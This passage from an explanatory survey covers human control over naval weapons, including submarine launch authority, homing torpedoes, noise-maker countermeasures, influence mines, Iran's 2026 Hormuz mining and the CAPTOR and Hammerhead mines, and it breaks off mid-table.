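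British submarines, by contrast, carry no such locks because they have to be able to act after the government has ceased to exist, according to *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), written by a retired rear admiral who once helped to manage the British system. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the captain of every missile submarine, and only the prime minister knows what it orders. A captain who suspects that an attack has destroyed the country has to complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. An enemy cannot rule out that the letter orders retaliation, and this uncertainty is meant to deter an attack.

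The British order to fire normally comes by radio. Two officers other than the captain use separate sets of codes to check that it is genuine. Since 1994 the missiles have had no targets assigned in peacetime, and they are usually at several days' notice to fire.

The United States and Britain thus planned for a loss of communication in opposite ways. An American crew cannot launch without a message, while a British captain who receives none may eventually have to open a letter that could order a launch. The same physical limits allowed both arrangements, so each government had to decide whether it feared an unauthorised launch more than a failure to retaliate.

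Neither arrangement guarantees that leaders can cancel a launch order if they change their minds. Weinstein argued that a submarine would very probably receive an order to stop, though he was defending the force against proposals to cut it. Gower is more cautious and says that a cancellation might not arrive before launch, so officials would advise a prime minister with doubts to delay the order until the last safe moment. After launch, nobody can redirect or destroy a British missile. The American committee also studied devices for destroying missiles in flight, but NTI found little public information about what became of the idea.

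### What a machine could take over

Much of what these crews do would be easy to automate. Software can keep a vehicle inside an area, wait for a set time, check a code and require several conditions to be met before firing. It can also end an attack if any single check fails, much like the American rule that a launch takes several people but one person can stop it. The coded lock already automates one safeguard, because it prevents a launch however strongly the crew believes one is justified.

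For tasks like these, a machine may well be safer than a person. On B-59 the temperature was 45 to 50°C, carbon dioxide had built up, and Orlov saw officers faint one after another. A program would not have become exhausted or furious. If the oral instructions allowed the nuclear torpedo only after the Americans had breached the hull, a program that checked the hull would not have fired it, since no breach appears in any of the three accounts.

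Yet the same rule could have failed badly an hour later. Arkhipov describes destroyers cutting across B-59's path at dangerously close range. An accidental collision could have holed the submarine, and a hull sensor could not have distinguished it from an attack.

Designers can also program a machine to respond to some kinds of uncertainty. It can hold fire when it cannot identify a target with confidence, or surface to ask for instructions, although surfacing exposes it. But besides any uncertainty about a sonar contact, the officers of B-59 had to consider whether the explosions were an attack at all, and nobody had told them about the signalling procedure. A programmer with the same information could not have written a rule for that situation. More capable software might have worked out what the explosions were, as Arkhipov did in Ketov's account, but the navy would then have been trusting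 a program to judge whether a war had started.

Running a second copy of a program only imitates a second opinion, because both copies will make the same mistake when given the same sensor data. Different designs would help, but in Ketov's account the second officer's position mattered, because he was still outside looking at the American ships when the first had turned to go below.

Refusal is the most difficult to assess, because navies do not want crews to refuse genuine orders. *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) gives a first-hand account of a launch drill aboard USS Pennsylvania, where the captain said that nobody on board wanted a launch but that "if tasked, we are going to execute that mission". Under the procedures, the crew checks whether an order is valid, not whether it is wise. A machine can decline to fire on grounds that its designers listed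 beforehand, so its refusal is another limit set before release, whereas a person can refuse for a reason that nobody anticipated.

People can also answer for their decisions afterwards, though not always fully. In December 1962 the Soviet commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow that, according to the National Security Archive, does not mention any incident aboard B-59.

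## Torpedoes that home on sound

With rare exceptions, submarine torpedoes in the Second World War could not receive signals after launch, whereas a captain out of touch with headquarters might still receive the next broadcast. Either the crew had to aim correctly before firing, or the torpedo had to correct its own course.

### Straight-running torpedoes

For more than seventy years nearly all torpedoes ran straight. Robert Whitehead, an English engineer working in Austria, built his first model in 1866. *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Torpedo Development* (Jolie, 1978) lists its performance as 6½ knots over 200 yards. Whitehead's mechanism held the torpedo at a preset depth, and around the turn of the century his son John added a gyroscope. A spinning gyroscope keeps pointing the same way, so the steering gear can use it to correct the torpedo's course. *Torpedoes and Their Impact on Naval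 Warfare* (Burke, 2017) calls the result the first modern guided missile, although the guidance only kept the torpedo on a course its crew had chosen.

To choose that line, the crew had to predict where the target would be when the torpedo arrived. They estimated the ship's range, course and speed and worked out a collision course, known as the firing solution. The angle by which they aimed ahead of the ship, λ, follows from

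sin λ = (ship's speed ÷ torpedo's speed) × sin β

where β is the angle between the ship's course and the line from the ship to the submarine. For a 15-knot ship seen exactly side-on and a 46-knot torpedo, λ is 19 degrees.

The weak point was the estimate of the ship's speed. While the torpedo runs, any error in that estimate carries the ship steadily away from its predicted position:

distance out of place = torpedo's run × (error in ship's speed ÷ torpedo's speed)

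Suppose a torpedo has 2,000 metres to run, and the submarine's crew estimates the target ship's speed at 15 knots when it is really 13. An American Mark 14, at 46 knots, takes 85 seconds to cover that distance, and by then the ship is 87 metres behind its predicted position. If the ship is 120 metres long and the crew aimed at the middle, the torpedo crosses 27 metres ahead of the bow. The electric Mark 18 left no visible wake but made only 29 knots, so the same error would put the ship 138 metres behind its predicted position, and the torpedo would miss by 78 metres.

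Shooting from closer in reduced the error, and crews also fired several torpedoes at once. By Jolie's figures, American submarines fired about 14,750 torpedoes at 3,184 ships and sank 1,314 of them, or roughly eleven torpedoes for each ship sunk. Bad aim was only partly to blame, because American torpedoes also had serious defects early in the war. But even a perfect torpedo would miss if the ship changed course after the crew fired.

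### Steering by sound

Torpedo designers were discussing homing early in the twentieth century, when ranges had grown long enough for small aiming errors to cause misses. Homing was meant to correct for those errors and for anything the target did after launch. According to the Naval Submarine League, serious development had to wait for the electronics of the mid-1930s.

The first homing torpedoes were passive, meaning they only listened. A ship's fast-turning propeller creates bubbles that collapse noisily, and hydrophones (underwater microphones) on either side of the torpedo pick up the sound. The torpedo's body partly blocks sound from the far side, so a ship to the left produces a stronger signal in the left hydrophone. A circuit amplifies both signals, subtracts one from the other and turns the rudder towards the stronger side. As the torpedo turns to face the ship, the difference shrinks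 and the rudder straightens. A second pair of hydrophones, above and below, can control depth in the same way.

A small fault in this arrangement could send the torpedo the wrong way. If the left amplifier was slightly stronger than the right, the torpedo would veer left even if no ship was there. Early designs avoided the problem by rapidly switching a single amplifier between the two sides, 108 times a second in one German model.

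The torpedo also had to be quiet enough to detect its target over the noise of its own propeller and motor. That noise rose steeply with speed, so designers had to trade speed for detection range. The earliest homing torpedoes were much slower than straight-running ones.

Even a torpedo that hears its target perfectly may be unable to turn sharply enough to hit it. If it always points at the ship's propellers, it has to turn faster and faster as it gets closer. It can keep pointing at them only while

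r ≥ k × R × sin θ

where r is the distance to the propellers, k is the ship's speed divided by the torpedo's, R is the torpedo's smallest turning radius, and θ is the angle between the ship's course and the line to the torpedo. The German T5 turned at 22 knots with a radius of about 73 metres. If it approached a 15-knot ship from directly abeam, it would lose its aim about 50 metres from the propellers. It would then pass behind the ship, circle and try again, usually from astern. The analysis in *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946), found that against an unsuspecting ship the torpedo would hit by the third pass at the latest.

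Passive homing works poorly against a slow ship or a deep submarine, and it fails against a submarine lying silent on the bottom. To overcome this, an active homing torpedo sends out a pulse of sound from a small sonar and steers towards the echo. The experimental American Mark 22 sent a 28 kHz pulse and received the echo on the left and right halves of its transducer, the device that converts electrical signals to sound and back. Unless the target was straight ahead, the echo reached one half slightly before the other. The circuit used this difference to find the target's direction and adjust the gyroscope's course, which the torpedo held until the next pulse.

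The surface, the seabed and particles in the water also return echoes. These are strongest just after the pulse, so the Mark 22's receiver was shut off for the first 40 milliseconds and then gradually became more sensitive. In 40 milliseconds, sound travels about 60 metres, far enough to reach a target 30 metres away and return, so the torpedo could not detect anything closer than that. The Navy abandoned the Mark 22 before finishing the design. Another active torpedo, the Mark 32, was ready only as the war ended, and the homing torpedoes used in the war were all passive.

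### The Mark 24

The first American homing torpedo entered combat 17 months after it was requested. The US Navy wanted a weapon that aircraft could drop on submarines, and scientists met at Harvard to discuss it on 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor. The Navy called it the Mark 24 mine for secrecy, but its users called it Fido. It was 2.1 metres long, weighed 308 kilograms and carried 42 kilograms of explosive. It ran at 12 knots for about ten minutes, circling until one of its four hydrophones picked up a strong enough sound. It was slower than most surface ships but usually faster than a submerged submarine of the time.

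The Naval Submarine League dates the torpedo's first success to 14 May 1943, when a US Navy flying boat sank U-640. Jolie dates its debut to July, with the sinking of U-160. The earlier date fits the production figures better, because the factory had delivered 500 torpedoes by May.

Jolie counts about 340 launches, 204 of them against submarines. Those 204 sank 37 submarines and damaged 18. American forces made 142 of the attacks and sank 31 submarines, a success rate of 22%, compared with 9.5% for depth charges dropped from aircraft. The other Allies sank six in 62 attacks, about 10%. Jolie attributes the difference to the Americans' better opportunities for training, so its users' skill still mattered even though the torpedo steered itself. A different article from the Naval Submarine League gives 346 attacks and 68 sinkings, but these figures appear to count the American share twice.

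The US Navy also adapted the design into the Mark 27, for submarines to fire at escort ships, and built a larger homing torpedo, the Mark 28. It fired only about 14 Mark 28s in combat, and four hit. Jolie attributes the disappointing result to late delivery, poor training, and a tendency to assume that homing would correct any mistake in aiming.

### The T5 and the noise-makers

Germany built its main homing torpedo, the T5, to attack the escorts protecting Allied convoys. Escorts were very hard to hit with a straight-running torpedo because they were small and fast, and often headed straight for the submarine. But their speed also made them louder, and so easier for a homing torpedo to find. The T5, which the British called the Gnat, ran at 24½ knots and could detect the sound of a ship from at least 550 metres. In the earlier example, a two-knot error would leave the ship 163 metres out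 of place for a torpedo of that speed, well within detection range.

German submarines first used their new homing torpedo on a large scale on 20–22 September 1943, against convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. The German command claimed 12 escorts sunk, but the Allies had lost three, at least two of them to the new torpedo. Submarine crews had orders to dive to 60 metres and stop their engines after firing, so they could rarely see the result, according to the history site WW2DB. Uboataces, another enthusiast site, reports that crews often heard a premature explosion and took it for a hit.

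The Allies had known about the torpedo for months and were already working on a way to decoy it. They adapted a device for sweeping acoustic mines, made of two parallel steel bars or pipes that clattered together as a ship towed them through the water. The British version, Foxer, used two of these noise-makers side by side, while the American FXR used one. The Canadian version was called CAT.

A noise-maker worked because the T5 could not distinguish one source of sound from another. Each side of the seeker added up all the sound it received. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* gives an example with two sources, one ten times as powerful as the other.

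| Source | Left channel | Right channel |
|---|---|---|
| Quieter source, to the right | −12 dB | +2 dB |
| Louder source, to the left | +8 dB | −3 dB |
| Both together | +8 dB | +3 dB |

Adding the power from both sources leaves the left channel about 5 dB stronger. The analysts assumed that a difference of 3 dB would move the rudder, so this torpedo would turn left, towards the louder source. A noise-maker 200 yards behind a ship could divert the torpedo in the same way.

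A noise-maker could fail once the torpedo had passed over it. If the torpedo detected sound poorly from behind, it would lose the noise-maker, and the ship would become the loudest source ahead. With two noise-makers side by side, the torpedo would still detect the second when it passed the first. The British therefore chose two, although the equipment was clumsy and hard to launch and tow. American analysts initially assumed that the torpedo detected sound equally well in all directions, and continued with one noise-maker because most of the evidence suggested that one was enough.

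In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two T5 torpedoes aboard. Measurements showed that the seeker was 42 dB less sensitive behind than in front, which cast doubt on the single noise-maker. But the noise-maker worked well in 20 test runs that October, for a reason that nobody had predicted and engineers worked out only after the war. The T5's rudder responded to a difference of 2 to 3 dB between the two sides against ordinary ship noise, but needed more than 12 dB close to the loud clatter of the pipes. The torpedo therefore kept turning long after it should have straightened, weaved widely and never passed directly over the noise-maker. The protection was partly luck, and another version of the torpedo, with a different amplifier, might have behaved differently.

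Towing a noise-maker also interfered with the ship's own sonar, restricted its movements and gave a submarine early warning of its approach. A ship could instead slow down. A homing torpedo could detect a ship moving at 7 knots from only about a fifth as far away as one moving at 15 knots, but the slower ship was easier to hit with an ordinary torpedo.

By the end of the war in Europe, the US Navy had counted 51 probable T5 hits, on 32 antisubmarine ships and 19 merchant ships. Seven of the antisubmarine ships had been towing noise-makers. The reference site NavWeaps puts the number of T5s fired at 640. The table compares these figures with Jolie's for the American torpedoes.

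| Torpedo | Main targets | Fired at targets | Hits | Sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 24 | Submarines | 204 | 55 (27%) | 37 |
| Mark 27 | Escorts | 106 | 33 (31%) | 24 |
| Mark 28 | Surface ships | 14 | 4 (29%) | Not given |
| T5 | Escorts | 640 | 51 probable (8%) | About 29 |

The T5's hit rate is the least certain, because the number fired is a German figure and the number of hits is an Allied estimate made before anyone had analysed the German records. Most T5s clearly missed, but they also had an effect beyond their hits, because they forced escorts to tow noise-makers such as Foxer across the Atlantic. German captains reportedly had orders not to fire a T5 near a noise-maker unless they were almost directly behind the target. Germany then developed the T11, which NavWeaps describes as less susceptible to Foxer.

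### Limits that protected the user

A torpedo that steers towards propeller noise may steer towards the submarine that fired it. Designers had to prevent this with limits set before release, most of which restricted where or when the seeker could take control.

The simplest safeguard was a straight run at the start. The T5's hydrophones could not steer it until it had travelled 500 metres, according to a firing table that the Allies recovered from a scuttled submarine; WW2DB gives 400 metres. The firing table also set a minimum range, so that the target's propellers would still be at least 200 metres ahead when the seeker took over. On later American torpedoes the crew could vary the length of the straight run, from 300 to 9,500 yards on the Mark 37.

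Depth limits protected vessels above or below the intended target. The Mark 24 stopped homing if it rose above a depth of about 12 metres, so that it would not attack surface ships. This also prevented it from attacking a submarine on the surface. The Mark 27 instead had a depth floor, which kept it away from the submerged submarine that had launched it.

Operating rules supplemented these mechanisms. Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when working with surface ships, although one such torpedo still chased the British escort carrier HMS Biter. The German orders to dive and stop engines served a similar purpose. U-972 disappeared, and some historians suspect that its own T5 sank it, but there is no proof.

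The crew could also choose what the T5 would do if it lost the sound, an event they would probably never know about. On one setting, for shots from ahead of the target, it kept circling until it detected the ship again. On the other, for shots from behind, it returned to its original course after a few seconds. Circling made sense when the ship was approaching, but if the ship was moving away, the torpedo would have fallen too far behind to catch it.

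None of these limits would have protected against an older danger, the circular run, in which a steering fault turns a torpedo back towards its launcher. On 26 March 1944 USS Tullibee fired two torpedoes at a Japanese transport near Palau, and an explosion sank the submarine soon afterwards. The only survivor's account suggested a circular run. On the night of 24–25 October, in the Taiwan Strait, USS Tang fired its last torpedo, a Mark 18. Men on the bridge saw it break the surface and curve to the left, but could not stop it or get the submarine out of its way. It hit the stern, and 78 of the 87 men aboard died.

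Neither submarine was sunk by a homing torpedo, although people sometimes cite such losses as examples of autonomous weapons turning on their users. The Mark 18 steered by gyroscope alone, and the first Mark 27s left the factory three months after Tullibee sank. The torpedoes failed to hold the course their crews had set; they did not select a target. The remedy was a separate device that could detect a torpedo turning back and stop the attack. American designers included an anti-circular-run device in the Mark 29, a homing torpedo they were developing in 1945. Since 1907, the law has also required torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

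### From the loudest noise to a classified target

The T5 treated any sufficiently loud noise as a target, so later designers added tests that a sound or echo had to pass before the torpedo would attack. An early example was the American Mark 37, in service from 1956, which in active mode checked echoes for the Doppler shift caused by a moving target. A submarine approaching at 5 knots would raise the pitch of a 28 kHz echo by about 96 hertz, on top of the shift caused by the torpedo's own movement. The torpedo could reject echoes from the surface and the seabed because they lacked this extra shift.

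The test also rejected some real targets, because a submarine produces no extra shift when it is stationary or moving straight across the torpedo's path. A stricter test makes the torpedo ignore more false targets but also miss more submarines. Moving decoys can also pass the test.

By the 1980s engineers were building such tests in software. Burke identifies the British Stingray as the first modern torpedo to make extensive use of microcomputers. Software allowed a torpedo to combine several kinds of evidence before choosing a target, as the Mark 48 does. It also let a navy change what counted as a target without building a new torpedo.

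The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Undersea Weapons Science and Technology* (2000) identified separating real targets from clutter and countermeasures as the core task of torpedo guidance. This remained difficult because submarines had become quieter and shallow coastal waters returned many false echoes. The committee was not convinced that the US Navy's research on guidance was keeping up.

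One obstacle is the size of the torpedo, which limits the width of its sonar receiver. The width of a sonar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the receiver. At 28 kHz the wavelength is about 5.4 centimetres, so a receiver half a metre across produces a beam about 6 degrees wide, which spans more than 100 metres at a distance of one kilometre. A submarine and a decoy 50 metres apart could both be inside that beam. Better software can compare how the two echoes change over time, but it cannot recover detail the receiver never captured.

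Engineers can also build a classifier with machine learning, training it on labelled recordings so that it learns which features distinguish a submarine from a decoy. It may find differences that no engineer would have thought to test. But a navy has few recordings of an enemy's newest submarines and probably none of the decoys that the enemy is saving for a war. A trained classifier's response to an unfamiliar sound is also harder to predict than the result of a fixed Doppler threshold, and a crew without a control link cannot correct its mistakes.

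### What was left for the crew to choose

The transfer of decisions to the torpedo was gradual, and in the early weapons it covered only the last part of the attack.

| Weapon | What people chose | What the torpedo selected |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-running torpedo | A particular ship, and the torpedo's course and depth | Nothing; it could hit any ship that crossed its path |
| Mark 24 | A submarine they had detected, and where to drop the torpedo | The strongest sound in range, below the depth ceiling |
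| T5 | A particular ship, the initial course and the response to a lost signal | The strongest sound in range after the initial run |
| Later torpedoes with target tests | A contact or search area, and when the seeker starts | Which contacts count as targets, and which one to attack |

When only one ship was nearby, the crew still chose the target in practice, but in a convoy the torpedo might home on a ship they had not chosen. Jolie writes that the wartime passive torpedoes "indiscriminately attacked the source" of a sound, and a T5 aimed at an escort could follow a louder merchant ship instead. That may explain some of the 19 hits on merchant ships, though the figures do not show which ships the crews had aimed at.

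A crew also chooses less precisely when the target is far away. After the war, the US Navy began using rockets to carry homing torpedoes out to the limit of a ship's sonar. One of these weapons, ASROC, entered service around 1962. The crew fired at a contact they judged to be a submarine, but it could move while the rocket was in the air, so the torpedo had to find it again after entering the water. If another submarine was closer, the torpedo might find that one first. When a torpedo is moored in a capsule, the crew chooses only an area of sea, not a particular submarine.

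## Naval mines that sense and select their targets

The oldest naval mines exploded against whichever ship ran into them. The American Mark 5, a contact mine from the First World War, floated below the surface on a mooring cable and had soft metal horns with glass capsules of acid inside. When a ship crushed a horn, the glass broke and the acid activated a battery that set off the charge.

A contact mine endangers only ships that touch it, so navies had to lay these mines close together, and one explosion could set off others nearby. The Mark 6 had a longer reach because it used a copper antenna that rose almost to the surface. When a steel hull touched the antenna, the steel, copper and seawater acted as a battery, and the current fired the mine. According to NavWeaps, 4 to 8% of the early Mark 6s in the North Sea exploded shortly after minelayers planted them, without a ship setting them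 off.

### Magnetic, acoustic and pressure sensors

An influence mine responds to a ship at a distance. A steel ship distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a magnetic sensor detects the change as the ship passes. The distortion weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance reduces it to about an eighth. Early magnetic mines had to rest on the seabed, because a moored mine rising and falling with the tide would detect a changing field and explode. Near the end of the Second World War, engineers solved this problem with a sensor that measured the total field around the mine.

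Acoustic sensors respond to sound at chosen frequencies, usually those of propellers, engines or sonar. The choice of frequency makes the mine slightly selective, since a large, slow propeller sounds different from a speedboat's.

Pressure sensors detect the drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship, which occurs because water speeds up as it flows past the hull. If the water under a ship moving at 10 knots flows past the hull 5% faster than the ship is moving, the pressure falls by about 1,400 pascals, as it would if the sea level dropped by 14 centimetres. A passing swell can have a similar effect, so designers usually pair a pressure sensor with another kind. Germany and the United States both developed pressure mines during the Second World War, but at first held them back for fear that the enemy would capture and copy one.

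Combining sensors also makes a mine harder to sweep. Minesweepers clear influence mines by imitating a ship's magnetic field or noise, and a mine that requires magnetic, acoustic and pressure signals together will not detonate in response to a sweeper that can produce only two of them. But these signals indicate little more than a ship's size, metal, noise and movement, and a tanker may resemble a warship in all of these.

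The United States used all three kinds of sensor against Japan in 1945. In Operation Starvation, B-29 bombers laid about 12,000 mines around Japanese ports and straits between March and August. NavWeaps lists 294 ships sunk and 376 damaged, 137 of them beyond repair. The U.S. Navy's *US Navy Mines* puts the number sunk at 650, but that figure probably includes damaged ships, because it is close to NavWeaps' combined total of 670.

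### Delays, counters and timers

The people who lay an influence mine can also limit when it responds. They set these limits before release, but some make it harder to predict which ship the mine will attack.

An arming delay keeps the mine inactive for a set time after laying. This gives the minelayer time to get clear and lets the mine settle so that waves and currents no longer disturb its sensors. Sutton (2026), in *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines*, reports that Iranian influence mines can wait several days before they activate. Ships may therefore pass safely through a newly laid minefield that becomes dangerous days later.

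A ship counter keeps a mine from firing until a set number of vessels have passed, mainly to defeat minesweepers. If a navy sets its counters at random between zero and nine, a sweeper that crosses the field five times will explode about half the mines and bring each of the others five vessels closer to firing. A mine set to nine attacks the tenth vessel its sensors register, and the people who set it cannot know whether that vessel will be a warship or a ferry.

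Some of the American Destructor mines of the Vietnam War, which were ordinary bombs with mine sensors added, had a "probability actuator" that left it partly to chance whether the mine responded to a given vessel. The purpose was to make the mines harder to sweep, but it also meant the user knew less about what they would hit.

Timers restore some of that control. A self-destruct timer explodes the mine after a set period, while a self-neutralising timer makes it harmless without an explosion. The first Destructors had a fixed self-destruct time, but users could select the time on later versions. An American drifting mine from the years around the First World War could float for one hour, the limit in the 1907 mine convention. The user has to estimate in advance how long the mine will be needed. If the period is too short, the field has to be laid again, and if it is too long, the mines may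 outlast the war.

### Mines that an operator fires by cable

Coastal defenders could keep a person in the decision throughout by using controlled mines, which are connected by cable to a station on shore. An operator there watches the channel and fires a mine when an enemy ship is in range. The operator can let friendly and neutral ships through, and can leave the field switched off when the war ends. In December 1941 the US Army held about 5,000 controlled mines for harbour defence, by NavWeaps' count, and the Navy brought another shore-controlled type into service in September 1944.

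People could control these mines through a cable, much as they control a torpedo while its guidance wire is intact, but for far longer. The cable has to run to a friendly shore, so it suits a country defending its own harbours but not one mining an enemy's.

An acoustic link could perform some of the cable's functions in distant waters. *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining*, a National Academies report from the early 2000s, suggests that a submarine or other platform could use sound to switch a minefield on or off or to sterilise it, and might be able to update the mines' target signatures. The report also notes that peacetime rules are looser for controlled mines than for armed ones, which gave the Navy a legal as well as a military reason to want such a link. The Navy's plan called for remote control, but the Navy had budgeted no money over the next seven years to acquire any new mine.

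Switching a minefield on and off still gives a commander much less control than the shore operator had. The commander could open or close the field to all ships, but could not single out one ship without knowing what was passing over the mines at that moment.

### Quickstrike

The main American mine today is Quickstrike, a family of bottom mines that aircraft have dropped in shallow water since 1983. Two of its three in-service versions are ordinary 500- and 1,000-pound bombs with mine sensors added. The Navy conceived the family partly because the Vietnam War had compromised its earlier mines. In 1973, as part of the operation to clear its Destructor mines, it had told North Vietnam how their sensors worked. A mine's rule for choosing targets is most useful while secret, since an enemy who knows it can sweep the mine or pass without triggering it.

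Quickstrike mines can respond to combinations of magnetic, seismic and pressure signals. The Navy developed a more capable sensor, the Mark 71, that could be programmed for particular kinds of vessel, such as quiet diesel submarines or fast patrol boats, but in the early 2000s it had no funds to buy any. The National Academies committee thought that poor selectivity was one reason the Navy disliked mines, because a minefield that cannot distinguish between ships restricts its owner's movements as much as the enemy's.

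A Quickstrike mine cannot move once it is on the seabed, so people control it largely by choosing where it lies. The Navy is developing an extended-range version with a wing kit that lets an aircraft place the mine precisely without flying over the spot. For covert mining, the Navy has the Mark 67, a converted torpedo that travels over ten kilometres from a submarine to a programmed location and then sinks to the bottom (StrategyPage, *Submarines*, 2015).

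### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran has recently shown how much a few mines can achieve without selecting targets carefully, though most of the public information comes from officials of the US, which is a party to the conflict. In June 2025, after Israel attacked Iran, the Iranian military loaded mines onto vessels in the Persian Gulf but did not lay them, according to MCAC's *Iran made preparations to mine the Strait of Hormuz, US sources say* (2025). Iran did lay mines in the war that began in late February 2026, and Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026) reports that the naval commander of its Revolutionary Guards ordered them into the main shipping lane through the Strait of Hormuz. US intelligence counted at least a dozen in March, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), and Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026) reported that Iran laid more in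 April.

One of the types was the Maham-3, a moored influence mine that rises on its cable to just below the depth of a ship's keel. Sutton describes acoustic sensors, to which Iran can add a magnetic one, but no way for the mine to tell a tanker from a warship. Iran had little need for this ability because the mines were meant for merchant ships. In *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*, Schuler (2026) reports the US Navy chief's view that the mines were meant to push shipping into lanes near Iran's shore, where Iran could control traffic and collect tolls.

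Iran may also have lost some control over its mines by losing track of where they are. The Jerusalem Post, citing the *New York Times*, reported that small boats laid many of the mines without a clear chain of command, and that US officials believed Iran could no longer locate them all.

In August 2026 the US military announced that it had cleared the main lanes through the Strait of Hormuz. Its teams had dealt with more than 200 mine-like objects, but officials told Axios that only 11 were mines and that Iran had properly deployed just a few of those. Days earlier, officials quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026) had said that Iran laid dozens. The early estimates may have been too high, or some mines may remain. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, notes that maritime authorities continued to warn of drifting and uncharted mines.

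There is thus much stronger evidence that Iran laid mines than that they damaged any ships. Schuler (2026) reports in *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* that Iran claimed in late November that two tankers had struck mines, but that maritime authorities had not substantiated this or most of its similar claims. On 29 November a US aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat that the US said was about to lay more mines. Missiles and drones also kept ships away from the strait, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to mines.

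### The Mark 60 CAPTOR

A mine that explodes where it lies can protect only a small patch of water, and in the deep ocean a submarine may pass far above or below it. A mine that carries a torpedo can send it after the target. By the end of the Second World War, American designers had considered putting a torpedo inside a moored mine. The best-known weapon of this type is the Mark 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", which the US Navy first deployed in 1979.

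An aircraft, ship or submarine could lay the mine. As its capsule sank, it lowered an anchor to the seabed, then stopped at a preset depth and floated upright on its cable. According to Military Periscope, the capsule's contents included a Mark 46 lightweight torpedo, a "threat analyzer" and a library of acoustic signatures. After an arming delay, the capsule began listening with passive sonar, which did not reveal its position.

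The details of the classifier are secret, but the general method is familiar from other sonar. A seven-bladed submarine propeller turning twice a second produces a tone at 14 hertz, and pumps, gears and generators add their own tones. Software can compare the combined pattern with recordings of known vessels. The VP-4 Association, a veterans' group from a US Navy patrol squadron, describes a system that could distinguish submarines from surface ships and ignored the signatures of friendly submarines. When a contact passed these tests, the capsule released the torpedo, which homed on the submarine by sound.

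The torpedo provided a second safeguard because the Navy had modified it to attack only submerged targets. If the classifier mistook a trawler for a submarine, the Navy would probably lose a torpedo, but the trawler should survive.

The descriptions of the CAPTOR mine do not specify how it treated a submarine whose sound matched nothing in its library. If it attacked any submarine it did not recognise as friendly, it would endanger neutral submarines and might attack a friendly one that sounded unfamiliar because of a damaged propeller. A new Soviet class could pass safely if the mine attacked only submarines it recognised as hostile, at least until the Navy had recorded one. The Navy could reduce the risk to its own submarines by keeping them out of the area, as it did when it assigned patrolling crews separate areas of water, but it could not correct the library of a mine already moored.

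The main intended targets were Soviet nuclear submarines in international and allied waters. The natural place for a barrier was the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap, which Soviet submarines based in the Arctic had to cross to reach the open Atlantic. A line of capsules could monitor the gap for long periods, leaving submarines and aircraft free for other tasks.

Published figures for CAPTOR's range and depth conflict. The VP-4 Association gives 8,000 yards (7.3 kilometres) at 28 knots or more, but this is the distance the torpedo could run, not the range at which the capsule could detect and attack a submarine. At 28 knots, the run lasts about eight and a half minutes. The torpedo would gain only 2.1 kilometres in that time on a submarine moving directly away at 20 knots, so it could not catch one that started further off. Its actual speed may be well above 28 knots, which would let it catch submarines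 from further away. If each capsule could cover 2 kilometres on either side, a single line across a strait 300 kilometres wide would need 75 of them.

The National Academies committee gives CAPTOR's depth as 150 to 600 feet (46 to 183 metres), while StrategyPage gives a maximum of 900 metres. The committee's figures may be for the depth at which the capsule floated, and StrategyPage's for the depth of water in which the Navy could anchor it. The committee's range may also be a mistake, since it gives the same range for a proposed replacement. Much of the Greenland-Iceland-UK gap is several hundred metres deep, and NavWeaps describes a listening method suited to deep water, so a mine confined to 600 feet of water would not have suited its main purpose.

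CAPTOR had a reputation for poor reliability, especially in its early years, but public figures on how often it failed are scarce. Figures on its classifier's errors would matter most here, because releasing a torpedo at the wrong submarine may kill the crew, while failing to fire wastes money. Combat provided no evidence either, since the United States, according to the National Academies committee, had attempted no significant mining since 1972, seven years before CAPTOR entered service.

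The Navy requested no sea mines in its 1987 budget, and the Naval Submarine League attributes CAPTOR's cuts to other procurement priorities. Interest in deep-water mines then fell as the number of hostile submarines in the open ocean declined. By the early 2000s the committee was calling CAPTOR "obsolescent", and the Navy was withdrawing most of its stock. The weapon never drew much protest, perhaps because it threatened only submarines and lay out of sight.

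### Hammerhead and foreign counterparts

The US Navy is now buying a successor, Hammerhead. Like its predecessor, it is a moored capsule, for intermediate and deep water, that detects a passing submarine and launches a torpedo at it. In 2022 General Dynamics Mission Systems won a $92.9 million contract to design, test and deliver the system, including prototypes. The Navy added $20.7 million in 2024 and $230 million in 2026, for deliveries through late 2028, according to Naval Today's *US Navy orders additional Hammerhead anti-submarine mine systems* (2026). The three awards total $343.6 million, while the Navy valued the 2022 contract with all options at a little over $275.6 million when it was signed, so the programme seems to have grown.

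One new feature of Hammerhead is that the Navy can lay it with an uncrewed underwater vehicle, so no aircraft or crewed submarine has to enter dangerous water. Where to place a mine is among the most important choices people make about it, and where Hammerhead ends up may depend on how accurately the vehicle navigates.

Less is public about human control. The Navy describes a weapon that can "detect, classify and engage" submarines, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. The Navy's published descriptions do not mention whether anyone can switch off a capsule, change its target library or approve a launch. An acoustic shutdown order would be technically possible if a transmitter were within range. The Navy may have built in such a link and kept it secret, or it may rely entirely on settings chosen before the mine is laid.

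Other navies have similar weapons. Russia has offered the PMK-2, a moored mine that releases a homing torpedo, and China has offered the EM-52, which launches a rocket-propelled charge from the seabed towards a ship above. It is even less clear how these weapons tell targets apart than how CAPTOR does. Estimates of total stocks provide little information about these advanced types. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) states that China may hold up to 100,000 mines, and the Stimson Center's *Five Things to Know About Iranian Minelaying* gives 2,000 to 6,000 for Iran, ranging from simple contact mines to influence types.

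### Traffic and false releases

The results of a minefield depend heavily on what passes through it. The table uses NavWeaps' figures for American and joint campaigns.

| Campaign | Mines laid | Enemy ships sunk or damaged | Mines per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
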